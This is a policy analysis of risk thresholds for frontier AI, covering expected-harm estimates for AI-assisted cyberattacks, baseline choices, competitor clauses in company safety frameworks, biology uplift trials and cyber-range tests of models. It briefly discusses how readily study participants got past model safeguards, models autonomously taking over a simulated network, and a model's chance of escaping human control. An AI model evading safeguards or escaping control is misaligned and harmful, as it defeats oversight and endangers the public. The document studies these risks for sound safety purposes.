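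Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collect examples of risk thresholds from other industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year exactly at that limit, they would expect one such failure every twenty years. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, an operator must usually keep reducing the risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it was worth.

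A number like this is of little use until the regulator has settled which dangers and what period it covers. The American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the old total of 90. A regulator who applied one limit separately to biological, chemical and cyber attacks assisted by AI would allow three times as much total risk as one who applied it to all three together. A limit on harm within twelve months would suit a company's annual planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

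AI regulators can't take a ready-made figure from other industries either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits.

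### The case for limiting risk directly

A risk threshold is attractive mainly because it limits harm itself, such as deaths or economic damage, whereas a capability threshold can single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Measuring harm in a common unit also lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently. Two capability thresholds, say one for hacking and one for persuasion, may unintentionally allow very different amounts of expected harm, which leads the developer to misallocate its safety budget.

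Koessler and colleagues add some practical advantages. A threshold ties a risk estimate to a decision, so a company can't commission an assessment and then ignore it. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an awkward estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Because a risk limit leaves the choice of safeguards open, regulators don't have to write today's methods into rules that will soon be out of date.

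They object to relying on such limits mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI well. They also take seriously the complaint that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with countless consequences that its makers cannot foresee and cannot reasonably be required to prevent. They answer that tort and criminal law already deal with this problem, because causing a harm does not always make someone liable for it. Regulators would have to specify which effects count. The case for a risk threshold is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the victims.

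Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody would have to decide how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. These are hard judgements, but companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend three steps:

1. Define risk thresholds, as a principled basis for decisions.
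2. Use them to help set capability thresholds.
3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

The second step needs a risk model, which describes how an ability could lead to harm. Suppose a regulator will accept a model only if it adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that experts estimate the added chance at 1 in 100,000 for a model that can help only with planning, and 1 in 2,000 for one that can also troubleshoot laboratory work. The regulator would then set the capability threshold at laboratory troubleshooting, and testers could check each new model for that ability without estimating the chance of an attack every time.

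This division of labour is sensible, but it still relies on experts to estimate risk, which is difficult. If their estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the capability threshold is in the wrong place, and precise test scores may make it look more scientific than it is. Koessler and colleagues allow for this by saying that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing a risk threshold might, for instance, oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. They would give more weight to the estimates as the estimates become more reliable, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

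### Why engineers can estimate risk and AI developers mostly can't

A one-in-a-billion failure rate is too low to measure by waiting for failures, so engineers break an accident down into smaller events that are common enough to count. If two independent pumps each fail once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the landmark example, split a catastrophic reactor failure into observable events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities, as Jackson and colleagues recount. The method works if analysts can list in advance most of the ways the system can fail.

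They can't do this for a general-purpose AI system, which has no fixed list of uses and operates in settings its developer never sees. Its failures may also be hard to notice, since a wrong answer can look just like a right one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that aviation mostly guards against accidents, whereas misuse is a major concern for AI developers. Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker can pick the worst moment to strike and will change tactics when a defence improves.

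The relevant knowledge is also split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. Governments hold the intelligence on how many people want to carry out attacks, how skilled they are and which targets are weak. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the numbers come largely from expert judgement. However, some types of harm are much easier to estimate than others. Cybercrime is frequent and people have tried to add up its cost, so it is the natural place to attempt a calculation.

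### An estimate for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, contains such a calculation. It starts from the expected harm of one kind of attack over a year:

Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. To find what AI adds, the authors work out this product with AI, subtract the same product without it, and sum the differences over ten kinds of attack. They then multiply by a factor s for the release condition:

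Added harm = s × Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h − N₀ × P₀ × h)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. For a model that anyone can use through a public service, s is 1. The value is lower if the developer restricts access, and can be higher if anyone can download the weights.

Take phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. Without AI, the authors assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which makes $80 billion. They then assume that a model as able as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would lead to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed:

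16,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The original 80 million attempts continue as before, so the subtraction leaves only the extra ones. The same applies to the other kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
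| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

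The authors compare this total with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's law on frontier AI. To stay within it, the developer must cut exposure until s × $67.9 billion is no more than $1 billion:

s = 1 ÷ 67.9 = 0.0147

Exposure must therefore fall to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access. If 1.5% of the exposure corresponds to $1 billion of harm, full public access corresponds to about $68 billion. For a stricter limit of $500 million, exposure would have to fall to about 0.74% of the public-access level.

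| Release condition | Overall factor | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.58 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.005 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The overall factor for vetted users combines separate factors for different attackers. The authors assume that identity checks and monitoring reduce exposure to unskilled criminals to 0.1% of its public level, but exposure to the most capable states to only 9%, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

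### How much weight the $68 billion can bear

The inputs are the authors' own priors, or starting guesses, chosen to show how the method works. The total without AI comes from outside research, though, which puts the global cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors then chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. If the true total were $100 billion, the added harm would be $13.6 billion and the permitted exposure would be about 7% of public access, compared with $135.8 billion and about 0.7% if the total were $1 trillion.

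They make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, because this holds across the whole interval. That check is useful, but it varies only the cost of cybercrime, not the guesses about extra attempts. The central estimate would fall below $1 billion only if those guesses were nearly 70 times too high. That is a wide margin, though nobody has measured the share of phishing attempts that exist only because of AI.

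The comparison also sets an annual total of $68 billion against the law's figure of $1 billion for a single incident. Phishing contributes $19.2 billion of that total through 1.92 million successful attacks at $10,000 each, far below the legal figure. The authors acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a rough point of reference.

Another problem is that the result hardly depends on how good the model is at hacking. The 60% success rate against large firms comes from a simulated network that Mythos Preview took over in six attempts out of ten. For a model that never succeeded, the estimated total is still $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, email fraud and other common crime. To meet a strict limit of $1 billion a year, that model would have to stay below 2% of public exposure (1 ÷ 49.9), and the far more capable Mythos Preview below 1.5%. The limit would therefore rule out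 public access to both. It would also cover a great deal of ordinary crime that safety frameworks were never meant to deal with.

The 60% is doubtful. Multiplying estimated chances for each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh as much, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy. Other simplifications could make the total too low or too high. The calculation leaves out any increase in success among criminals who were already active. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion, not $19.2 billion. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of defensive AI. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from common crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, about $18 billion would remain.

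For these reasons the calculation is more useful as a list of things to measure than as a forecast. It shows that the case for releasing a model to vetted users depends on how often identity checks let the wrong person through, how often attackers steal accounts, and how well the model's refusals hold up, all of which an auditor could measure. The paper proposes that stronger safeguards begin when a model first completes a standard simulated attack with a fixed amount of computing, not when the dollar total reaches a set level. So although it treats expected harm as the basic quantity, it recommends a capability threshold for cyber, much as Koessler and colleagues would.

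### Why there is no figure for biology

For biological attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same formula, with casualties in place of dollars, but has no numbers to put into it. There have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so N is close to zero. Nobody has measured the chance of getting through every stage from planning to release, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Later data on breaches can correct a wrong cyber estimate, but there are no outcomes to check a biological estimate against.

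The authors also looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network. It had to be hard enough that models don't already get top marks, be validated by other groups, and cover the whole path to an attack. They found no test that met all three requirements. Anthropic's trials measuring how much its models help people come closest, but they aren't standardised and outsiders can't repeat them.

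They instead specify how a future threshold could work. Panels of experts would estimate, as a range, how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and a computer would combine these estimates in many simulations. The threshold might apply if the model doubled the overall chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations. The improvement would have to come mainly at the stages that stop attackers today, such as obtaining the material, stabilising it and spreading it. Otherwise a model could cross the threshold just by being good at the reading and planning that models already do well. Experts have not yet produced the estimates for those stages that stop attackers.

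Better panels would make the guesses more disciplined, but nothing could confirm them. Nuclear engineers also deal with catastrophes that almost never happen, but they can count how often pumps and valves fail. No comparable record exists for the stages of a biological attack. Harm estimates are therefore more reliable for frequent, fairly small harms than for the rare catastrophes that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

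### The choice of baseline

Any estimate of added harm needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is less clear which baseline to use. The main candidates are a world without AI, the AI available in some fixed year, and the models that rival developers offer today.

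The choice matters a lot when there are many releases. Suppose the yearly chance of some terrible attack is 1% without AI. Five companies then release models A to E, one after another, each a little better than the last. Attackers always use the best model available, and each release raises the chance by 0.4 percentage points. A rule forbids any release that adds more than 0.5 points.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added to a world without AI | Added to the world just after A | Added to what rivals already offer |
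|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.8% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.2% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 2.6% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| E | 3.0% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If the rule compares each release with rivals' current models, all five releases comply, and the chance of an attack triples. The rule stops model B if the baseline is no AI, and model C if the baseline is fixed in the year of model A.

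Alaga and Chen (2025) criticise the last column of this table. Their workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. Ziosi and colleagues summarise Alaga and Chen's worry as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. The Frontier Model Forum calls much the same thing "risk creep" and notes that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody else.

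A related example comes from measurements of how fast AI itself improves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold for automated AI research that applies when a company's models improve five times faster than trend for at least three months. The authors measure progress with an index that combines many test scores, and they insist on a trend from a fixed period. If the trend kept absorbing each new acceleration, a model might never break it. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's score rose by 9 points in 61 days, which is about 54 points a year. That is 3.3 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year. But the step just before it, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, had already run at 35 points a year, and compared with that the new step was only about 1.5 times as fast. (Over the full three months or more that the rule requires, the ratio to the fixed trend was 2.7,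 so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.)

Fixed baselines have their own problems. Jackson and colleagues expect that it will become harder to find out how attackers perform without AI, as attackers build AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't see. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and give AI to only some of them. The threat also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline frozen in 2021 or 2023 doesn't reflect that. The hardest case is a sixth model, F, that is exactly as good as E. F adds 2 percentage points compared with a world without AI, so the rule forbids it. But if E is already available to everyone, keeping F off the market may not prevent any attacks.

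### What companies may do when a rival is less careful

Several safety frameworks provide for a situation roughly like Model F's. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies considered marginal risk relative to other companies' models. The table gives the wording in force in October 2025.

| Company | How rivals' models came in |
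|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google | It could adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached the critical level only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model |
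| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to existing tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon | It looked for help beyond what public research and existing tools provide, which might include other models |

OpenAI's clause, which still appears to be in force, has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk level and to press the American government to regulate. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the authorities, but by October 2024 the exception was much broader. Anthropic has since replaced that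 policy, though the current version still allows such comparisons.

The argument for these clauses is the collective action problem that Anthropic also cited in defence of version 3.0. If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, a company that holds back may lose customers without lowering the total risk. OpenAI says a rival's release would limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. Google says some of its protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back the companies that keep to it and might be impossible to sustain without rules for everyone.

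Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but show that a company would have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Companies struggle to judge the abilities of their own models, let alone a competitor's. A rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret, which would make them look weaker than they are.

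Even with perfect information, the argument holds for deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 80 would find and use the unprotected model. The careful company's safeguards can still stop the other 20. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

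For accidents the argument is much weaker. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use such chatbots, so a second careless company adds its own victims. The same applies to losing control of a system. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

or nearly double. A rival's carelessness gives a company no reason to relax here, because the rival's model doesn't replace the risk from its own.

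Williams and colleagues also doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Other industries do use marginal comparisons, but these tend to set a higher standard. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The competitor clauses instead let a company compare itself with its least protected rival. OpenAI's promise to stay better protected than that rival constrains it, but its protections could still become much weaker than they were.

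A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, makes the moral objection more bluntly. It asks readers to imagine a laboratory that alters viruses and has such poor security that it runs a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, or about 11% a year. Few people would excuse it on the grounds that other laboratories were equally careless. As Williams and colleagues point out, biosecurity experts do sometimes treat the added risk as low when several laboratories already work with the same virus, but they do so under strict official oversight, which frontier AI lacks. One commenter on the LessWrong post replied that people who build advanced AI instead justify it by claiming that their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. The author answered that the post was aimed at the growing use of marginal risk in policy, and added that with only three to ten frontier developers,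 one company's share of the risk should be three to ten times smaller than the total.

The opposite danger is that companies excuse themselves by pointing to what they expect their rivals to do. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates took future competing models into account, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. The companies could then share responsibility for the result even though each had predicted its rivals' behavior correctly.

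The best argument for the clauses therefore applies only when an equally capable model is already freely available, attackers know about it, and the danger is deliberate misuse. Even then, it concerns what a company should do about a dangerous model, not whether the model is dangerous. A company can separate these two decisions by using a different baseline for each. According to Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic did this in 2025. It used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model's risk before safeguards, and considered rivals only when deciding which safeguards to require. Under this approach, model F in the example would still count as dangerous, and the company would have to explain publicly why it was releasing the model with weaker protection.

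## What do biology studies show about the distance between ability and harm?

AI companies' thresholds agree most on biology. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), six companies' frameworks use slight variations of the same threshold. A model meets it if the model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. The companies haven't agreed on how much help is significant. The Forum also cautions that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. It would use the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards.

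Researchers have almost no real attacks to learn from, so they have measured what models know and what people can do with a model's help, both at a desk and in a laboratory. The closer the studies come to real laboratory work, the smaller the measured effect of AI has been.

### What models know

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, built the widely used Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each comes with a list of statements, and in the hardest version a test-taker earns credit for a question only by marking every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could look things up. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

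This is strong evidence that models hold knowledge that people once needed an expert for, but weaker evidence of danger. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

The verdict can also depend on which test a company picks. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 several before releasing it in May 2025. On the virology test, Anthropic set the line at the experts' average score. Opus 4 scored above it, but so did Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic had judged far enough below its weapons threshold to release with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic also used 33 questions about biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte, and set the line at matching or beating experts on 27. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than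 Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the hand-marked scores unreliable.

Developers have since made their tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, because tests built on charts from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own. Both tests are harder to pass by recalling facts, but neither measures whether a person could do the work at a bench.

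### What people can do at a desk

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and the company Scale AI. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several AI models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computing task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

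Novices with AI got a little over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for those without it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%.

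AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people without it scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. The researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper, so AI may have been helping mostly with finding information. But the result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The overall effect is large enough to take seriously, even though the results on the written tests come from only ten people. The study's conclusion about safeguards is less well supported. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But a test that leaves out hazardous material, such as the virology one, may give safeguards little to block.

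Anthropic's trials come closer to misuse because participants write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, which specialists grade. In the trial with Claude Sonnet 3.7, novices did somewhat better with the model than without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for using very small samples, such as 8 to 10 people.

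In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview. They averaged 0.64 with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, and again the graders judged no plan fully workable. These trials measure something closer to an attack than a quiz does, but the result is still a grader's opinion of a document, since nobody tests the plans.

### What people can do in a laboratory

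In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. Earlier trials had involved ten people or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and 77 of the 153 people also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

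The participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
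| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |

The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

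This surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%.

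### Why the high scores and the small effect can both be correct

The simplest explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill. A model can describe what healthy cells look like, but a novice has to recognise them and keep them free of contamination. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos can show what text has to describe.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a task people were supposed to learn from a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

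The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any hands-on work. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed during the hands-on work.

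But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Hands-on work was still a serious obstacle, since 17 of those 29 failed. But about half of the people who attempted the task were working from a wrong plan, which a better model could fix.

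Users may also fail to get information that a model could provide. Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, by 49.2% to 25.3% on one molecular biology test. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify a problem. However, neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells.

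The small number of successes makes the main result fragile. With two more successes, the AI group would have reached 7.8% and overtaken the other group. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. About five out of six people in each group also failed at assembling DNA, so AI's help with an early step had little chance to affect the final count.

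Finally, the models were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions better. This makes a larger effect plausible today, but checking answers to old questions tests only the models, not people using them. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. The best laboratory evidence therefore covers models more than a year old, and the evidence about current models comes from tests further from harm.

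### What Anthropic decided in May 2025

Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 before results were available from either of the two larger studies. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed the weapons threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below that threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Zhang and colleagues also count the weapons-planning trials among the reasons for this decision. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that when the company can't rule out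 the risk, it wants to "bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

The safeguards included separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking for purposes such as legitimate research. Anthropic said it might remove the new protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

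Participants in the laboratory trial could also use Opus 4, along with rival models, so readers can compare the conclusions different rules would have led to for much the same technology. The fifth rule in the table is hypothetical.

| Rule | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: act if the model matches virologists | Above the experts' average | Stronger safeguards, and for Sonnet 3.7 too |
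| Capability: act if it matches experts on 27 weapons questions | 17 out of 33 | No change |
| Capability: act unless the company can rule the ability out | Mixed tests, worried outside testers | Stronger safeguards |
| Effects: act if a laboratory trial shows uplift | No significant difference | No change |
| Effects: act unless a trial rules out a doubling of success | Upper limit of 2.62 | Stronger safeguards |
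| Context: act according to who has access | Public service, mostly unknown users | Stronger safeguards for the public, exemptions for vetted laboratories |

The burden of proof matters more here than whether the rule measures ability or effect. The two rules that require someone to rule out danger lead to stronger safeguards, while a rule that requires proof of an effect does not. The context rule handles vetted laboratories sensibly, but only because someone already suspects the model is dangerous.

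### Whether to wait for measured effects

The main argument against waiting is that the harm, though too rare to measure, is too large to risk. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial. If a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the forecasters' median estimate would be 0.7%.

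At 0.3% a year, such an outbreak would happen about once in 330 years, and at 0.7% about once in 140 years. Nobody could notice that change by counting outbreaks. But if each outbreak killed 100,000 people, the difference would amount to

(0.007 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 400

extra expected deaths a year. The inputs are guesses, and the forecasters disagreed enormously. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the yearly chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. The calculation still shows why a threshold that waits for observed harm is useless here. It also shows how far a laboratory result is from harm, since the forecasters thought that a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

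A laboratory trial doesn't have to wait for an outbreak, but it is still slow. One of the trial's authors wrote in METR's account that the study took a team of four more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, no more than some question tests, so finding people who could run it was the greater obstacle. The results appeared almost nine months after Opus 4 was released. If Anthropic had waited for them before adding the stronger safeguards, the public would have used the model without those safeguards for those months.

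Even then, the trial would not have settled the matter. Anthropic's threshold assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to work, while the trial's participants had 156 hours. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

The reply is that tests of ability can trigger burdensome safeguards without showing that there is any risk. Filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions and use extra computing power, though Anthropic expected both effects to be modest. A more serious problem is that such tests may no longer be able to rule out danger in any new model. METR notes that companies used to do this by showing that models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of these tests. If a company must use safeguards until its tests rule out a dangerous ability, and the tests can't do so, the safeguards become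 permanent. Anthropic was still applying them to Mythos 5.1 more than a year later, for the same reason.

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 still looks right, because the safeguards were narrow and could have been removed later, while the possible harm was vast and irreversible. But the decision is not evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to think that it wasn't, at least when used by novices over eight weeks.

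METR recommends separating the decision to develop safeguards from the decision to require them. Companies would build and try out safeguards early, and in-depth trials about twice a year would check whether the quicker tests still reflected what people could actually do. Between trials, a company might have to tolerate somewhat more risk. METR accepts this only where a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which rules it out for a model with downloadable weights.

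## What do cyber tests and real incidents show?

Testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it from start to finish, whereas nobody can safely try out a biological attack. In 2026, several models also broke into real companies' systems while testers were measuring their abilities. Researchers can therefore compare test scores, official ratings and actual harm for cyber.

### Attacking a simulated company

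A cyber range is a simulated network in which experts have planted a series of weaknesses, so that an attacker who gets past one can attempt the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

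Simpler tests, known as capture-the-flag tasks, ask a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A range also tests whether the model can keep going. If a model had a 95% chance of getting past each of the 32 steps, and only one try at each, its chance of finishing would be

0.95³² = 19%

At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing every step would be 72%. A small gain in reliability can therefore make full completion usual where it had been rare.

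In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports Mythos Preview's first result, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests in which both models did better.

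| Model and test | Full completions |
|---|---|
| Every model before April 2026 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later test | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

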